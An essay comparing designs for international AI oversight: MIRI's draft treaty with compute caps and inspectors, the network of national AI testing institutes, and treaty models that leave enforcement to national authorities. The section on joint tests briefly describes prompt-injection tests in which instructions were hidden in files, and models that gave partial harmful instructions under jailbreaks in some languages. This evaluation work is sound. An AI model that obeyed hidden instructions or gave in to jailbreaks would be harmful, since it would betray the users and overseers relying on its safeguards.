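The means are much less developed than the aims. Altman gave his fullest description in a July Financial Times article, which outlined a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) called enforcement "the open question". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) made a similar complaint about the plan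 AI companies had put to the G7. A US-led forum would also have a competitor, since China and 28 other countries have created the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The company plans research on the systems this would need, and admits that someone would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Anthropic's release is consistent with its promise, which is conditional, but it makes the promise easy to mock.

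Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a different structure in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It combines national testing laws with a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", a phrase an opponent of the UN might use. The coalition could eventually admit other countries that met its standards. Until then, it would be hard to reconcile with a verified pause, which needs China's participation from the start. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that Anthropic's report never mentions China, and doubts that Beijing would take part.

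Support for building the tools extends beyond the chief executives. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about pacing automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the missing technical and governance tools, Fortune (2026) reported. IFP recommends using the existing US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

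### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

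The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that much computation. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to report their code, data and planned computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. A technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

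Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. One H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years at full speed, to reach the ban. They could pass the lower threshold in about a week. A hundred hidden groups of 16 could reach the ban in a week too, if their owner found a way to split the work perfectly. At the 2025 prices in the report, those chips would cost about $50 million, which is well within a government's means.

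The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, because their threefold yearly improvement would otherwise undo the limits on hardware. Verification would include whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers. Members would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Scher and colleagues |
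|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Common standards from a US-led forum | Compatible national rules within a coalition | Binding limits on computation, chips and research |
| Inspecting | Not specified | Verification by methods still to be developed | Inspectors on site, with access to code and data |
| Stopping development | Coordinated slowdown when needed | Companies pause if rivals verifiably do | Technical body can halt a run |
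| Excluding others | Access for those who follow the rules | No advanced chips for adversaries | Chip export controls, then sanctions or disruption |
| Deciding | Governments and experts, led by the US | Each member state for itself | US and China by consensus, each with a veto |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

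### Which powers would draw attack, and what limits would cost

The Chinese inspector's signature would be the hardest feature of MIRI's draft to defend in the United States. An opponent could truthfully say that an American company needed Beijing's permission to train a model far smaller than GPT-4, even though American officials would have the same power over Chinese laboratories and no decision could pass without American consent. Other countries would also have grounds to complain, because the treaty would bind them while two governments made the decisions.

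Letting inspectors report objections to a training run, but not block it, would answer the American complaint. Assurance would then depend on how the host government responded to the report. The IAEA works this way, and Iran's case illustrates how little its reports may achieve once a government starts ignoring them. Delay is also more serious for AI, because a training run may finish before diplomats agree on a statement.

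An exemption for national security would reduce opposition more than any other limit, but it is also the most dangerous one to grant. The United States could close some nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors without hiding anything essential, because everyone already knew it had nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to break an AI agreement would move its training run into an exempt building, so exempting a tenth of the world's chips would reduce the agency's assurance of compliance by far more than a tenth.

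Counting the chips that enter a military data centre would give inspectors some oversight of it without revealing what runs inside. Inspectors did similar work under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 1994. American and Russian inspectors kept permanent watch outside certain facilities and examined any vehicle large enough to hold a restricted item. If AI inspectors counted 10,000 H100s going into a data centre, they would know that the site needed at least four months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The count would set a ceiling on what the government could be doing there, though the ceiling would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

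The agency should address fears of espionage by accepting limits like the one the Senate placed on chemical samples. MIRI's draft already forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. This reduces assurance only modestly if inspectors can bring equipment they trust and do the analysis on site, though the host will want to be sure that the equipment is not a spying device.

Requiring search warrants would hinder AI inspections more than inspections for chemicals or uranium. An operator could delete the records of a training run in minutes while inspectors waited for a warrant, whereas radioactive dust can reveal a secret laboratory years later. Requiring warrants would be acceptable only if the chips kept logs that their owner could not alter.

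The charge of mass surveillance fits the restrictions on research much better than the limits on hardware. A rule that starts at sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000, would not affect an ordinary household. But to enforce the research restrictions, governments would have to keep track of what thousands or tens of thousands of scientists were working on, which is uncomfortably close to what Peter Thiel warns about. Dropping those restrictions would remove the best argument for calling the agency tyrannical, but the hardware limits might then remain effective for only a few years.

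Opponents will also say that an emergency power never ends, and supporters have no settled answer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says it is unclear under what conditions limits should be relaxed. A treaty could lapse after five years unless national legislatures renewed it, which would give voters a regular chance to end it. But a government that was tired of inspections would also know in advance how long it had to wait for them to end.

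## A network of national AI institutes

An inspection agency would need a treaty, which would give populists something to campaign against. National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, can work together without one, and a network of ten members has done so since 2024. Its supporters hope technical officials with no power over anyone will be too dull to provoke a backlash. The experience of older networks of bank regulators suggests they are partly right. But the recent history of the American institute suggests that a government can weaken the network without attacking it.

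### How government networks work

In *A New World Order* (2004), the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that many problems cross borders and need common rules, but that people do not want a distant authority to have coercive power over them. She therefore proposed that national officials who do the same job in different countries deal with one another directly.

For AI testing, this could work as follows:

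1. Officials agree on a method, such as how to measure whether a model will help with fraud.
2. Each institute tries the method, often on the same model, and they compare results.
3. They publish guidance based on what they learned.
4. Each government decides whether to write the guidance into law, use it in its own tests or ignore it.

Only the fourth step has legal effect, and each country takes it domestically. No country delegates authority to a secretariat or pools it with others through voting. Officials can usually join the network without ratification by a legislature, and they can leave just as easily.

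The best-known example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks set up in 1974 after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, left foreign banks unpaid. Its members come from 28 jurisdictions, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed on a minimum for the capital that banks hold to absorb losses:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Loans to companies counted in full and most home loans at half their value. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million in risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million in capital. American regulators adopted these requirements through national rules, without a treaty vote in the Senate. More than 100 countries eventually adopted them too, most without a seat on the committee.

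Domestic law determines what an AI institute can do with shared guidance. The European Commission, whose AI Office belongs to the network, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The American institute relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding statement, but Kenya took the last place in it, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Silicon UK's *US To Host International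 Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* notes that China was absent, although it had attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park a year earlier.

The network has little legal basis. Its members adopted a mission statement that describes them as "technical organisations" and the network as a forum for expertise (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024)).

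They also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, which governments and foundations pledged separately rather than through a common budget. The largest pledge for the first year, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name left out "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes.

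In 2026 the network has focused on testing methods. In February it published a list of testing practices that members agreed on and questions they had not settled. At a July meeting in Seoul it completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on automated tests of language models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which includes advice on choosing suitable tests, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. The guidance is meant for independent evaluators, who are not required to follow it.

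### What the joint tests found

Members have published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama 3.1 405B | Small differences in method could change the results |
| Language strand, early 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in nine other languages were within about 10–15% of English |
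| AI agents, mid-2025 | Singapore, UK | Four unnamed models | Two agents passed 46% and 23% of fraud and privacy tasks on average |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand of the second exercise, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Cantonese, models gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

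The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test. In the first, testers asked an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and it passed if it refused. In the second, they gave the agent an innocent task with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and it passed if it ignored the instruction without refusing the innocent task.

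The low pass rates sound alarming, but they partly reflect incompetence. An agent that could not work its tools on some of the innocent tasks also failed. The sample was small too. With 158 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 158) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between two languages could be chance.

The most useful findings were about testing itself. Other AI models graded the agents' work, and they disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, usually because they were too lenient. In the hacking tests, which Britain led, 13% of one model's failed attempts on one benchmark and 40% of the other's showed signs of faults in the test environment. A government that relied on such a test to block or allow a release could easily be wrong.

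The results of these exercises could not have delayed a dangerous release, because the models that the institutes named were already public. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no published joint exercise by the network after the one on agents.

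### Whether the United States still takes part

The United States is still formally a member, but its participation has been uneven since Trump returned to office in January 2025. The American institute was left out of the Paris AI summit early that year, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and it did not join the exercise on agents.

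In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. A few days earlier, he had said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again to match the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

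The centre stayed in the network despite that mission. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) the government said that taking part would promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The announcement credits the centre with founding the network, although its predecessor did so under President Joe Biden. The Seoul guidance builds on an American draft, and in July UK AISI still listed the United States as a member. The administration denounces globalist schemes but evidently accepts a body whose standards it helps to write.

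The larger problem is that the US institute may have little capacity left to take part. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader, since one director was hired and fired within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

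The centre still publishes methods. In early December, NIST was asking for comments on the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what people can do. But the public and other governments can no longer count on seeing the results of the centre's tests. NIST does list two assessments from earlier in 2026, of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which are both Chinese models.

The White House has also moved closer to the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to move there and report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, and a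 foreign institute cannot check whether the findings have been softened. In September, the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Whether networks escape backlash

The Basel Committee has lasted more than fifty years despite criticism from politicians. In January 2017, Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, told Janet Yellen, then head of the US Federal Reserve, to stop negotiating financial rules with "global bureaucrats in foreign lands". Yellen replied that the committee's standards did not bind the United States. In 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to outsourcing American decisions on bank capital to international bodies. But the United States stayed, and the committee was not among the 66 bodies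 that Trump ordered the country to leave in January 2026.

The committee's recent trouble came from national adoption, not from populists. In 2023, American regulators proposed rules to complete Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. Banks paid for television advertisements against it, and in September 2024 the Fed's head of supervision offered a much weaker version, then left that post a few months later with no final rule in place. Britain postponed part of its own reform, citing uncertainty about American plans, and the EU twice delayed its rules on trading risks. An AI network would have the same difficulty if the United States quietly failed to adopt a common test and other governments then worried about putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

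A network of central banks and supervisors working on climate risk had less success keeping American support. The Federal Reserve left the Network for Greening the Financial System on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. In a two-sentence statement, the Federal Reserve (2025) explained that the network's work had broadened beyond the Fed's legal mandate. The Fed's governors voted 5–0 to leave, with two abstentions, according to Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*.

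The official reason may be sincere, since the Fed's mandate is narrow and its chair had said for years that it should not make climate policy. The timing suggests that politics mattered too. Republicans in Congress had criticised the membership, as Associated Press' *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization* (2025) reported. Two other American members soon followed:

- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, announced its exit on 21 January. Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network* (2025) noted growing scrutiny of American regulators' part in international bodies that have no treaty.
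- A Treasury office that deals with insurance left on 30 January, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) linked that decision to an executive order from Trump.

All three left within two weeks, whereas leaving the WHO took a year. The climate network could continue without them. NGFS (2025) replied that it still had 143 members and that the Fed had led none of its workstreams. The same departure would be much harder for an AI network to withstand, because most of the companies it wants to test are American.

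The Fed left the climate network but stayed in the Basel Committee, which works in much the same way and has no more legal power over the Fed. Subject matter seems to have made the difference, as it did for the bodies on the January 2026 list. This helps explain why the AI institutes now talk about measurement and security. Washington accepts their work as long as it concerns hackers, weapons and Chinese models, but could become less accepting if they recommended slowing down American companies.

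There is little direct evidence that obscurity protects a network, and one item on the January list counts against the idea. The United States left the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories, a group of technical institutes that very few American voters can have heard of. Low visibility probably prevents popular campaigns against a network, but it also means that there is no public pressure to stay in it.

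### Who watches the officials

Small technical choices can be political. In the exercise on agents, the institutes had to decide whether it is wrong for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A privacy lawyer and a nurse might well disagree, and the answer affects which models pass. Few journalists or legislators follow such discussions, but companies do. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to get its way on subjects that voters ignore. If so, the dull work that protects a network from populists also exposes it to capture by the industry.

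The guidance is only advice, and elected governments can reject it, but by the time a legislature sees a finished standard, ten institutes may already be using it. Publishing drafts for comment in every member country, as NIST does in the United States, would let outsiders object earlier. The Canadian institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about how tests work while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon, according to UK AISI.

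### The countries left out

The network represents 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 EU members. It does not include China or India. A small group of like-minded governments can agree on a test faster than the whole UN could, and other countries can use what the group publishes, including the test questions from the second exercise. The institutes can also examine some Chinese models without China's cooperation, but only those that developers such as DeepSeek release for anyone to download.

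Membership does not bring equal influence either. Adan and colleagues coded what every institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but according to the records, Singapore ran them. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models in any exercise, so money does not fully explain the division of work. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

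This affects the quality of the tests. The AI graders made the most errors in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes that built the grading system were not the best placed to notice these errors. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Then, if a leading member left, more than one or two countries would still know how to run each test.

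### What remains when a government loses interest

Member governments can use their own laws to make a company hand over a model, but the network itself cannot. A shared testing method would make this easier, since a company could take one test instead of ten. An institute without such a law depends on companies' goodwill, which they may withdraw when a test result could delay a product.

A government can also weaken its own institute while staying in the network. Unlike withholding UN dues, this breaks no commitment to anyone abroad.

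Once other countries have learned a shared measurement method, they can keep using it even if a government loses interest or a president pulls officials out of meetings. When the United States did not take part in the exercise on agents, the British-led team still used the American centre's version of a hacking test, because the code was public.

AI tests go out of date much faster than bank capital ratios, because models improve until a test is too easy or developers train them on the questions. The procedures for designing and checking a test should last longer than the questions, so the network had good reason to focus on guidance. But even an excellent method is of limited use to a British or Japanese institute that cannot access the next American model.

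Members could at least make it harder for a government to weaken its institute unnoticed. The Basel Committee reviews whether its members' rules match its standards and publishes a grade. In 2014 it rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". No penalty followed, but banks and investors could see the rating. The AI network could publish a yearly review of whether each institute has a permanent director, enough money, access to unreleased models and freedom to publish its findings. At present, much of what outsiders know about the American institute's condition comes from journalists and anonymous former officials.

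## Treaties that leave enforcement to national authorities

National AI institutes can agree on how to test a model, but they cannot require companies to have their models tested. A treaty could oblige each government to make testing compulsory under its own law, without creating an international inspectorate. Supporters expect this design to provoke less resistance because no foreign official would give orders to a company. Older treaties have left decisions to national authorities in several ways, with mixed results.

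### Subsidiarity and the yellow card

The EU's version of this idea is subsidiarity. The EU may act only if member states cannot do the job well enough themselves and the EU can do it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The principle does not apply in the few areas that belong to the EU alone, such as customs. The 1992 Maastricht Treaty made subsidiarity a general rule to balance the EU's growing powers.

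The hard part is deciding who judges. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, assesses its own proposals first. Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to object through a procedure known as the yellow card, which works as follows, according to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*:

1. Each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes, making 54. Where a parliament has two chambers, each chamber has one.
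2. A parliament has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" that a draft law breaches subsidiarity.
3. If the objections add up to a third of the votes (18), the Commission must review the draft. For police and criminal justice, a quarter (14) is enough.
4. The Commission then keeps, changes or withdraws the draft, and gives its reasons.

If national parliaments cast a majority of their votes against an ordinary draft law and the Commission still keeps it, the European Parliament or 55% of governments can stop it on subsidiarity grounds. National parliaments have never triggered this "orange card", though they have reached the lower threshold three times.

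| Draft law | Votes against | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the right to strike and cross-border business | 19 of 54 | 18 | Commission withdrew it but denied any breach |
| 2013, a European public prosecutor | 18 of 56 | 14 | Commission kept it; 20 countries went ahead without the rest in 2017 |
| 2016, pay for workers sent abroad temporarily | 22 of 56 | 19 | Commission kept it; it became law in 2018 |

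Even the one apparent success is doubtful, because the Commission attributed the 2012 withdrawal to a lack of political support for the draft. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), a resolution on how the system works, noted little evidence that objections lead the Commission to change its drafts significantly. The arrangement for the public prosecutor came closer to respecting national choice, but only because unwilling countries could stay out.

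Parliaments also differ greatly in how much they use the procedure. *National Parliaments' 3rd Yellow Card* (Kreilinger, 2016) reported that Sweden's parliament sent 50 objections between 2010 and 2014, while those of Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia sent one each. A conference of parliamentary committees has asked for the threshold to be lowered to one quarter. The Commission replied that this would need a treaty change (Agence Europe, *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*). A lower threshold would produce more reviews, but the Commission could still go ahead after each one.

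### Why the yellow card did not help keep Britain in the EU

In February 2016 Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, obtained a stronger version of the yellow card procedure to offer voters before the Brexit referendum. The European Council (2016), where the EU's national leaders meet, agreed that if national parliaments with more than 55% of the votes objected to a draft law within 12 weeks, governments would drop it unless it was amended to meet the objections. With 28 members holding two votes each, that meant at least 31 of 56 votes. None of the three yellow cards would have qualified, since the largest had 22 votes. The agreement lapsed when Britain voted to leave.

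The third yellow card came six weeks before the Brexit referendum, and Kreilinger thought it could be "political dynamite". Ten of the 11 parliaments that objected were in Central and Eastern Europe. The draft they opposed would have stopped employers from undercutting local pay with workers sent from abroad, so a British voter who worried about cheap foreign labour had reason to side with Brussels against those parliaments.

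People voted Leave for several reasons, so the result does not prove that a real national veto would also have failed. But "Take Back Control" was a demand for the power to refuse rules, and the yellow card only let national parliaments object to them. An AI treaty could improve on this by automatically suspending a new rule once a third of national legislatures had objected, though a minority could then hold up an urgent rule.

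### Human rights judges and the room they leave governments

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU. The court can find that a government has violated someone's rights, but it often leaves national authorities some room, called the margin of appreciation, to decide how a right applies. In a 1976 case about a schoolbook with a chapter on sex, the judges let Britain decide what the protection of morals required, reasoning that national authorities know their own country better. The margin is wide on questions where European countries disagree, and there is none for torture.

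Britain pressed for more deference after the Court ruled in 2005 that the country's blanket ban on voting by prisoners was unlawful. The result was Protocol 15, which added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the preamble of the European Convention on Human Rights. It took effect in August 2021, after every member had ratified it. The voting dispute had already ended in 2018, when the other governments accepted as enough Britain's decision to let a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote.

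Protocol 15 did not settle the wider argument. In May 2025 nine governments, led by those of Denmark and Italy, published a letter complaining that the Court made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. By December, 27 governments had signed a similar statement. On 15 May 2026 all 46 adopted a declaration on migration in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova. Kanstinger (2026), in *Committee of Ministers*, summarises its main points:

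- The level of ill-treatment that blocks a deportation should stay "high and constant".
- National authorities have a margin of appreciation when they weigh a convicted foreigner's family life against public safety.
- Governments may try "new approaches", such as centres in other countries for people they want to deport, if they still respect the convention.

The declaration also reaffirms that governments must obey the Court's judgments, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection of human rights* (2026). It encourages the judges to follow the governments' views but does not bind them, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court*. The Council of Europe reported that its secretary general, Alain Berset, called the declaration a signal of "firm support" for the Court. Rights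 groups criticised it, according to McNeil and McGrath's *Dozens of European nations sign off on new interpretation of rights convention* (2026).

Deference has probably helped to keep governments in the convention. The nine that signed the 2025 letter ranged from Denmark's Social Democrats to Italy's right-wing populists, and all were still members a year later. Deference has done less to satisfy parties that compete for voters who dislike the Court. In Britain, both the Conservatives and Nigel Farage's Reform UK have promised to leave the convention. Governments also demanded another concession within four years of the one in 2021, and they may have learned that pressure works.

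This deference harms foreigners facing deportation, most of whom cannot vote in the country trying to expel them. AI oversight would have a similar problem on a larger scale. If a government is lenient with its own developers, many of the people this puts at risk live abroad and have no say in the decision.

### A court that lets national courts go first

The International Criminal Court (ICC) may take a case only if no country with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. This rule, called complementarity, gives national courts the first chance to handle a case. But the ICC's judges decide whether a national effort is genuine, so a government can lose control of a case if they find that it isn't.

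Britain benefited from the rule. In 2020 the ICC's prosecutor found reason to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes in Iraq, and noted that no case had been submitted for prosecution after more than ten years of British inquiries. The prosecutor still ended the examination because the evidence did not show that Britain had shielded suspects. Britain remained a strong supporter of the ICC, but victims might reasonably ask what the national inquiries had achieved.

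The rule did not keep the Philippines from leaving the ICC. The court's prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs in February 2018, and Duterte announced the next month that the country would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect in 2019, but the ICC kept jurisdiction over killings committed before then. The Philippines later asked the court to leave the matter to Philippine investigators, but the judges refused because they found that those investigators were not doing enough. Police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague.

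Complementarity appeals to governments that expect the ICC to accept their own investigations and prosecutions as adequate. A leader who expects the court to find them inadequate has a strong reason to leave. Complementarity has not persuaded the United States either, which is urging members to withdraw even though it could keep Americans out of the ICC by investigating them itself.

An AI treaty could copy the rule by letting outside evaluators in only after a national regulator had missed a deadline to act. That would spare competent regulators most of the intrusion. However, someone outside the country would still have to decide that a regulator had failed, and a populist government would contest that decision.

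### Climate targets that each country sets for itself

The Paris Agreement of 2015 leaves even more to governments. Each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, reports on progress and submits a new target every five years. Countries face no penalty for missing their targets. Negotiators accepted this arrangement partly because the United States Senate would not have approved binding targets. President Barack Obama joined the agreement without seeking the Senate's approval.

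In June 2017, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, complaining of heavy economic burdens from an agreement he described as non-binding. A government that disliked its emissions target could have ignored it without legal penalty. The exit took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until the United States rejoined under President Joe Biden. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month, he also included the UN climate convention, the agreement's parent treaty, in a list of 66 bodies and treaties to leave.

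Letting countries set their own targets therefore brought the United States into the agreement but did not keep it there. A president could join without the Senate, so the next president could leave without it. The design worked better with other countries, since none followed the first American exit and almost every country has joined. But their targets together fall well short of the agreement's goal for limiting warming.

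A more basic reason not to copy the Paris Agreement for frontier AI is that the danger may depend on the least careful country. One country's missed emissions target makes the global total slightly worse, but a single AI regulator could let through a model that harms people everywhere. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. It calls for a minimum standard that every country meets, and targets that each country picks for itself don't guarantee one.

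### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to set such a minimum without international inspectors. The proposal has four steps:

1. An International AI Organization agrees on minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each government puts them into its own law. It might license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
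3. The organisation certifies countries, not companies. It checks whether a country has adopted the rules and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.

The main models are the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which evaluates countries' controls on money laundering. None of them can punish a country directly, so they rely on national authorities for enforcement. The American aviation regulator, for example, judges whether other countries meet the UN aviation agency's standards, and can bar airlines from the United States if their home countries do not.

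Trager and colleagues argue that the arrangement preserves national sovereignty, because governments choose how to apply the standards. It would also need no special treaty powers, since the penalties come from each member's own trade law. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of paying for a specialised regulator.

A stricter version would certify only countries that also enforce the trade ban. Punishing a rule-breaker takes political effort, so each government would normally rather leave it to another. Under this condition, a government that failed to punish rule-breakers would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others could abandon the condition, or even the whole regime.

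American populists could still object that a foreign body was grading laws passed by Congress and threatening a boycott if it disliked them. The United States tolerates similar audits in aviation, perhaps because it also audits other countries. Giving it a leading role in judging other countries' AI regulators might win more support for certification in Washington than any clause about sovereignty.

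The proposal covers only civilian AI. It also assumes that customs officers or regulators can tell which products rely on forbidden models. A ship has to enter a port, but a company can use a foreign model over the internet to design a product that shows no trace of it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted a binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024, after negotiations that included the EU and 11 non-member countries. Governments that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain, and set up national oversight. They report to a conference of participating governments, which cannot fine anyone or block a model.

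The exemptions are broad:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could itself affect human rights or democracy.
- For private companies not working for the state, each government chooses between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures".

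Ukraine chose other measures when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, because it covers the months when a developer trains a model and first learns what it can do.

These concessions, several of which the United States and its allies had sought, helped attract signatures. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first ten signatories, Irish Tech News reported. By June 2026, the convention had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). But a signature alone does not oblige a country to apply the convention. The United States signed under Biden, and after Trump's UN speech its ratification looks very unlikely.

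The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, the same day that ministers adopted the migration declaration. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. After Albania signed in June, the Dutch Treaty Database still showed no date for the convention to take effect for the EU. Governments were evidently quicker to sign the treaty than to ratify it, even though it is flexible and its duties are modest.

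### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a new agreement on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

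The announcement does not say whether the compact would be legally binding or who would enforce it. Because the G20 has no inspectors and works by consensus, enforcement would almost certainly fall to national authorities. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

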